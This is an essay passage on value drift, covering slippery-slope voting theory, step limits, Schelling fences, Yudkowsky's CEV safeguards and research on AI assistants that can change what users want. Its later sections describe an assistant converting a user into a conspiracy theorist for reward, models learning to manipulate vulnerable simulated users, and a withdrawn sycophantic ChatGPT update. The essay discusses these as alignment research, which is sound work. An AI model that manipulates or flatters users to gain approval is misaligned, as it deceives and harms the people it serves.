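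A person would have less reason to refuse the first step if she could trust those who come later to stop. Economists have studied the same difficulty in voting, where a reform may change who votes on the next one. *Dynamic voting in clubs* (Roberts, 1999) examines groups whose members decide who else may join, such as trade unions, workers' cooperatives and the European Union, and shows that, under plausible conditions, majority voting in such a group has an equilibrium even though its decisions change the electorate. *Dynamics and Stability of Constitutions, Coalitions, and Clubs* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2012) develops a general theory of decisions that shift political power.

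For example, in a village with 100 landowners and 150 tenants, this can block a reform that everybody wants. Each person's score measures how well off they are per year.

| Arrangement | Who votes | Each landowner | Each tenant |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: the old order | Landowners | 5 | 1 |
| B: votes for tenants | Landowners and tenants | 8 | 5 |
| C: votes for tenants, and the land divided | Landowners and tenants | 2 | 9 |

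Both groups prefer B to A, perhaps because giving tenants the vote would end the riots. But at B the tenants have 150 of the 250 votes, which they would use to move to C. The landowners foresee this, so they compare 5 at A with 2 at C and stay at A. As Acemoglu and colleagues put it, people may resist an efficient change because of the further changes it will bring.

The landowners might still accept the reform if C came late enough. Over 40 years, the old order gives each of them 200. If B lasts k years before the tenants divide the land, the reform gives each of them 8k + 2(40 − k), which is more than 200 only if k is greater than 20.

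A longer chain can also make the first step safe. Suppose that dividing the land would bring in 400 seasonal labourers as voters, who would then abolish private farming and leave each tenant with 3. The tenants now prefer to stay at B, where they have 5, so the landowners can safely give them the vote. This illustrates another general finding of the theory, that an arrangement can be stable because the alternatives that powerful groups would prefer are unstable. It also means that a reform will not necessarily lead to every outcome it could eventually make possible.

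The theory assumes that preferences do not form a cycle, as they do for the man who moves between Berlin, Paris and Rome. Acemoglu and colleagues can then work out which arrangements will last, given the one a society starts with. Their voters keep the same preferences, but the reasoning also applies to people whose values change, because a person with new values is in effect a new voter. For example, a farsighted Gandhi who cannot bind himself would refuse the first pill, because the Gandhi who decides about the sixth will have different values.

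A first step can also make the next one cheaper without changing anyone's values or right to vote. Volokh (2003), in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, calls this a cost-lowering slippery slope. For example, voters might want street cameras that do not record, but once the city has paid for the cameras, it can add recording cheaply. Someone who objects to recording therefore has a reason to vote against even cameras that do not record.

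The result of a rule that looks ahead depends on the forecast, however. Many members of Parliament who voted to ban the British slave trade in 1807 did not expect Parliament to abolish slavery itself in 1833. If they had, some would probably have voted against the ban, so their poor foresight may have helped the reform.

### Counting the steps

The reader who saw that his rule would protect racists suggested a compromise that allowed only two or three steps between a person's present values and the extrapolated ones. He thought this would let people change while keeping the result from being horrifying. The extrapolated self could later raise or lower the limit.

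With a limit of three steps, Armstrong becomes the fourth Armstrong, who cares about all living things. If the fourth Armstrong then reviews the limit and grants three more steps, he becomes the seventh, so the rule allows the harmful sequence in two stages. If the first Armstrong reviews the limit instead, the rule stops the sequence, but it is then only a veto he uses occasionally.

The review of the American reforms would have come after desegregation, when interracial marriage was the next step. The public might well have rejected it, since Gallup found in 1968 that 20 per cent of Americans approved of it and 73 per cent disapproved. But people could have raised the question again, and approval did rise. A limit with local reviews would therefore probably have delayed this reform without preventing it, and done little to stop the harmful sequence.

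A count of steps also doesn't measure their size, and people can disagree about the count. Desegregation was a single step in the list above, but a historian could divide it into dozens of court cases and local decisions. Anyone who wanted to evade a limit of three steps could present many changes as one.

A review still has the advantage of giving people time to see how a change has turned out. Americans who opposed interracial marriage in 1968, for example, could watch what happened to the couples. The limit would work better if it required a certain number of years before the next step instead of a review after a certain number of steps.

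### Persuading the first self

Another reader, Carinthium, proposed a debate in which the last self's values count only if he can persuade the first. If the fourth Armstrong can persuade the first but the seventh cannot, the process stops at the fourth.

The rule probably handles Armstrong's sequence well, since the arguments in it are poor and the first Armstrong could say so. For the American reforms, the result depends on who represents the start. Someone who opposed interracial marriage because he thought the children would be sickly could learn that he was wrong. In 1965 Leon Bazile, a Virginia judge, refused to overturn an interracial couple's conviction, reasoning that God had placed the races on separate continents. A visitor from 2000 could teach him a great deal about genetics and history, but Bazile might answer that none of it was evidence of what God wanted.

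Carinthium accepted this consequence. In one version of his rule, each side follows its own standards of proper argument, and if those standards are incompatible, the first self presumably stays unconvinced. He also said we may have to accept that a racist's values would not extrapolate to anything else. That is consistent, but it gives the most protection to people who are most stubborn at the start.

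Other readers worried more about the first self giving in too easily. One, khafra, considered limiting the debate to written if-then statements with a probability attached to each, which might keep out hypnosis. He wasn't sure that it would, or how many racists such a debate would convince. Rules strict enough to prevent manipulation may also exclude the things that change people's minds. A slaveholder is probably more likely to change his mind after years of living beside free black neighbours than after reading a list of conditional probabilities.

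Stopping at the last self who can persuade the first also assumes that persuasion gets harder along the sequence. But if each Armstrong is more intelligent than the one before, the seventh may be a much better debater than the fourth. The first might then agree to destroy all life after refusing to extend his concern to plants.

One reader suggested a more cautious version, thinking the word "coherent" in CEV implied that the first Armstrong must approve the second before the process could continue. The second would plead his case to the first, who would never be deleted. If the first keeps this role throughout, he hears about changes one at a time and may notice a bad argument before it leads to others. But he may also get used to agreeing, and if he changes his mind after each hearing, he is no longer the first Armstrong.

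### A line drawn in advance

In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, Scott Alexander recommends that people choose a fixed limit before they take the first step, and arrange for something to hold them to it. The name "Schelling fence" comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, who studied how people who cannot talk to one another coordinate by choosing the option that stands out. The limit may be arbitrary, but people must recognise it as special.

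If Gandhi doubted his oath to stop at five pills, he could give his most valuable possessions to a friend and tell the friend to destroy them if Gandhi took a sixth. This works only if the later Gandhi cares more about those possessions than about another million dollars, so it has to rely on a value that the pills don't change.

A line can also work by changing how someone sees the choice. If Alexander has decided to stop his computer game at midnight because it is a natural stopping point, he can see his choice as stopping then or playing all night, since no later time will stand out as clearly. He doubts he could hold himself to 12:10 as well as he could to midnight.

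Groups can use such lines too. Alexander imagines a country where 49 per cent of people are atheists who hate religion, and 51 small religions have 1 per cent each. A Zoroastrian who dislikes Taoists, Sikhs and Jains may welcome a government ban on all three. But the ban would leave only 48 per cent to defend the remaining religions against the 49 per cent who want to ban them. The religions would have been safer if they had agreed at the start to defend one another. Real societies have too many opinions for everyone to negotiate such a pact, so people rally around simple rules such as free speech for all.

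A fixed limit would have stopped Gandhi at 95 per cent, and would stop Armstrong if he put it in the right place. It fails with the American reforms because people at the start would have set the limit to protect slavery. In 1861, to keep the southern states in the Union, Congress passed a constitutional amendment that would have forbidden any later amendment giving Congress power over slavery in the states. The Civil War made it moot before enough states had ratified it. If enough had, abolishing slavery lawfully in 1865 would have been much harder.

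Exceptions can weaken a line without removing it. Several European countries ban Holocaust denial but still protect speech in general, and Alexander thinks tradition has turned this exception into a new line. But a reader pointed out that the best-known American exception, falsely shouting "fire" in a theatre, comes from a Supreme Court opinion that upheld an activist's conviction for distributing pamphlets against conscription. The judges treated the pamphlets as a danger to the public similar to the false shout.

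Rizzo and Whitman's *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent* uses the layers of an argument to help explain why such lines give way. People make decisions by applying rules, choose rules based on theories, and choose theories within broader research programmes. A fixed limit is a rule, so it constrains decisions directly, but it does little to restrain people who come to accept a theory that makes the rule look pointless.

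### Keeping separate paths open

The last of these rules does not require anyone to judge the endpoint in advance. People divide into groups that change their values separately, no group may impose its values on the rest, and everyone can see how the other groups are doing. Nobody closes off a path until there has been time to compare the results.

Suppose each of five groups has a one-in-three chance of ending with terrible values. If their outcomes are independent, the chance that all five end that way is 1 in 243, and the chance that most of them do is about 21 per cent. If they all read the same books and copy one another, the chance that all five end with terrible values could be close to one in three.

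Five Armstrongs who began with the same wish and lived apart might come to want very different things. If only one of them wanted to destroy all life, the others would have good reason to look for his mistake. But he would also want to destroy the others, so the rule gets the harmful sequence wrong unless someone is strong enough to keep them apart.

The United States did something like this with slavery, though not as an experiment. Pennsylvania began gradual abolition in 1780, while Mississippi kept slavery until the Civil War ended it. The free states showed that an economy could flourish without slaves, but nearly four million people were still enslaved in 1860. The rule would have allowed abolition in some states and delayed it in those that needed it most. People who live under the worst values suffer while the comparison continues, and they often cannot leave.

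Someone must also compare the groups, and each group will probably judge the others by its own values, as the free and slave states did. The comparison is most useful for factual questions, such as whether freed people can support themselves, and for finding which results depend on accidents. One of Armstrong's readers observed that a hundred heartwarming stories might make him care more about others, and a hundred stories of people mistreating each other might make him care less. If groups that heard the different sets of stories disagreed, each would have some reason to doubt that its values came from facts and good reasoning alone.

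### How CEV tried to limit drift

Yudkowsky had already thought about drift when he proposed CEV. He described three warning signs. One is the distance between a wish and the person as they are now. Another is "spread", or unpredictability, as when chance determines whether a person will want a banana tomorrow. The third is "muddle", or inconsistency, as when a person would refuse a banana if offered one but complain if not offered one.

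All three make the machine more cautious, and they weaken the case for promoting something faster than the case for preventing something. Yudkowsky imagines an 80 per cent chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. He thinks that the machine should probably stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist, but that it shouldn't encourage people to fill their lives with cheesecake. If people's wishes become too chaotic to predict, the machine should leave the question open, ask a programmer or shut down rather than guess.

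This would give the seventh Armstrong little power to carry out his plan, because few other extrapolated selves would share it and many would object. But the difference between "yes" and "no" is not always clear. The seventh Armstrong could present his plan as a "no" by saying that he wants nothing done, only that animals should stop eating one another. A distant self who has drifted can also obstruct a good reform by predicting that people will regret it.

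Yudkowsky demoted these safeguards in the same essay. He came to see them as guesses about what would make a world pleasant to live in, and thought they should not bind the machine at the beginning. If they did, humanity might find it too hard to replace a poor starting design with a better one. He preferred to let people's extrapolated wishes rewrite the process if those wishes agreed strongly enough. But the process could then remove its own protection against drift. He does say that he could imagine handing the world to wishes nobody today can understand, but that he would want a reason people today can understand.

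### When a helper can change what people want

More recently, in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) compared rules for deciding which of a person's preferences an AI assistant should satisfy if those preferences change. Their model adds a "cognitive state", θ, to the usual description of a decision problem. This state includes whatever affects how the person judges events, and the assistant's actions can change it. The same action may therefore score well with one θ and badly with another.

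They compare eight objectives for the assistant. None of them works everywhere.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final | The person at the end | Gives earlier selves no say at all |
| Initial | The person at the start | Can lock in early preferences |
| Natural shifts | The person as they would have become without the assistant | Gives up on helping them improve on that |
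| Constrained real-time | The person at each moment, with influence forbidden | Often leaves nothing to do |
| Myopic | The person now, ignoring all later effects | Still permits quick manipulation |
| Privileged | One chosen self, such as an idealised one | Someone must choose |
| ParetoUD | Every self the person could become | Often permits only inaction |

In one example, an assistant can show Bob conspiracy theories. He dislikes them at first, so the assistant loses 100 points, but the first showing turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later one earns 100 points. Over two rounds the assistant breaks even, and over three or more it scores highest by converting him. This way of scoring is called the real-time objective. It resembles a local rule because it judges each round by the values Bob holds at the time.

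A person's starting values are no better as a guide. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the assistant learns his preferences, an assistant that pursues this initial objective will keep him one. If he recovers, it will try to convert him back. The initial objective can also lead the assistant to change what people want. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek longs to be a poet, even though he knows it would not make him happy. The assistant gives him the motivation he lacks, and he becomes a poet who hates being one. Judged by his earlier preferences, the assistant should keep him a poet.

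Carroll and colleagues propose ParetoUD to avoid such harm. Write EU_θ(π) for the total that someone in state θ would expect from the assistant's policy π, by their own lights. The assistant may follow π only if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(doing nothing), for every state θ that the person could reach.

Among the policies that pass, it must choose one that can't be improved for one of these selves without becoming worse for another. The rule gives every self along the way a veto, including selves that never come into existence. It protects Bob, but it would also have blocked the American reforms, because some people at the start preferred that nothing be done. Carroll and colleagues admit that inaction is often the only policy that passes.

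Carroll and colleagues also point out that good and bad influence can look identical in the model. Suppose someone dreads exercise, a coach pushes him into it, and he comes to love it. The numbers could be the same as Bob's, yet most people would be glad for him. Applying any of the eight objectives therefore requires a moral judgement from outside the model. They are still cautiously hopeful, because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of how to do it.

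Their model assumes that the assistant knows what a person prefers and how those preferences will change, which makes the problem easier than it is in practice. In late 2024 Marcus Williams, Carroll and several others studied actual language models, training them on ratings from simulated users. Even when only 2 per cent of these users were open to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while treating the rest normally. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that flattered people excessively, and said that training on users' ratings had probably contributed. Both cases show that rewarding approval can produce bad influence, but neither involved measuring lasting changes in anyone's values.

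### The case against freezing present values

Even if every rule for guiding change has such faults, people have a strong reason to change their values. In *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* (2015), the philosopher Evan Williams argues that our own society is probably doing something terribly wrong on a large scale without realising it.

He argues from history that most earlier societies did so. They kept slaves, persecuted heretics or waged wars of conquest, and many of the people responsible had clear consciences. It would be a remarkable coincidence if we were the first to get everything right. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about CEV. He wonders which of our ordinary practices will one day look like crimes, and gives keeping chimpanzees in cages and sending children to school as possible examples.

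The historical argument is open to the circularity objection, since people whose values had merely drifted would also think that earlier generations did terrible things. The argument is stronger if it relies on cases like slavery, where the victims knew at the time that something was wrong.

Evan Williams's other argument, which does not rely on history, is that a society can go wrong in many ways. It may be mistaken about who matters, such as animals, foreigners or future people, or about what it owes them. It may also have the right principles but be wrong about the facts. To avoid catastrophe, it must get all the important questions right. If there are fifteen such questions, and it has an independent 95 per cent chance of getting each one right, it has only a 46 per cent chance of getting them all right.

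The questions are probably not independent, since someone who is wrong about pigs is likely to be wrong about chickens too, and this somewhat raises the chance of being right about all of them. But 95 per cent is generous for several of the questions. Many thoughtful people already believe that factory farming is a catastrophe, and someone who disagrees can hardly be certain that those people are wrong.

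This counts heavily against any rule that lets present people veto whatever they dislike. It also gives us reason to judge a rule by what it would do if other people applied it. Yudkowsky asks what advice he would give to terrorists who were programming a superintelligence and honestly wanted to avoid ruining the future. He would not advise them to build in their present values, and he thinks he should follow the same advice himself.

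But the argument does not favour every change, because if we are probably wrong about something, we could also replace a correct value with a mistaken one. Evan Williams recommends research to find out where we are going wrong, and institutions flexible enough to act quickly once we know. Research should help whether the greater danger is stagnation or drift. Flexibility is harder to assess, because it would let a society quickly abandon a terrible practice, but also the values that would have led it to reject the next one.
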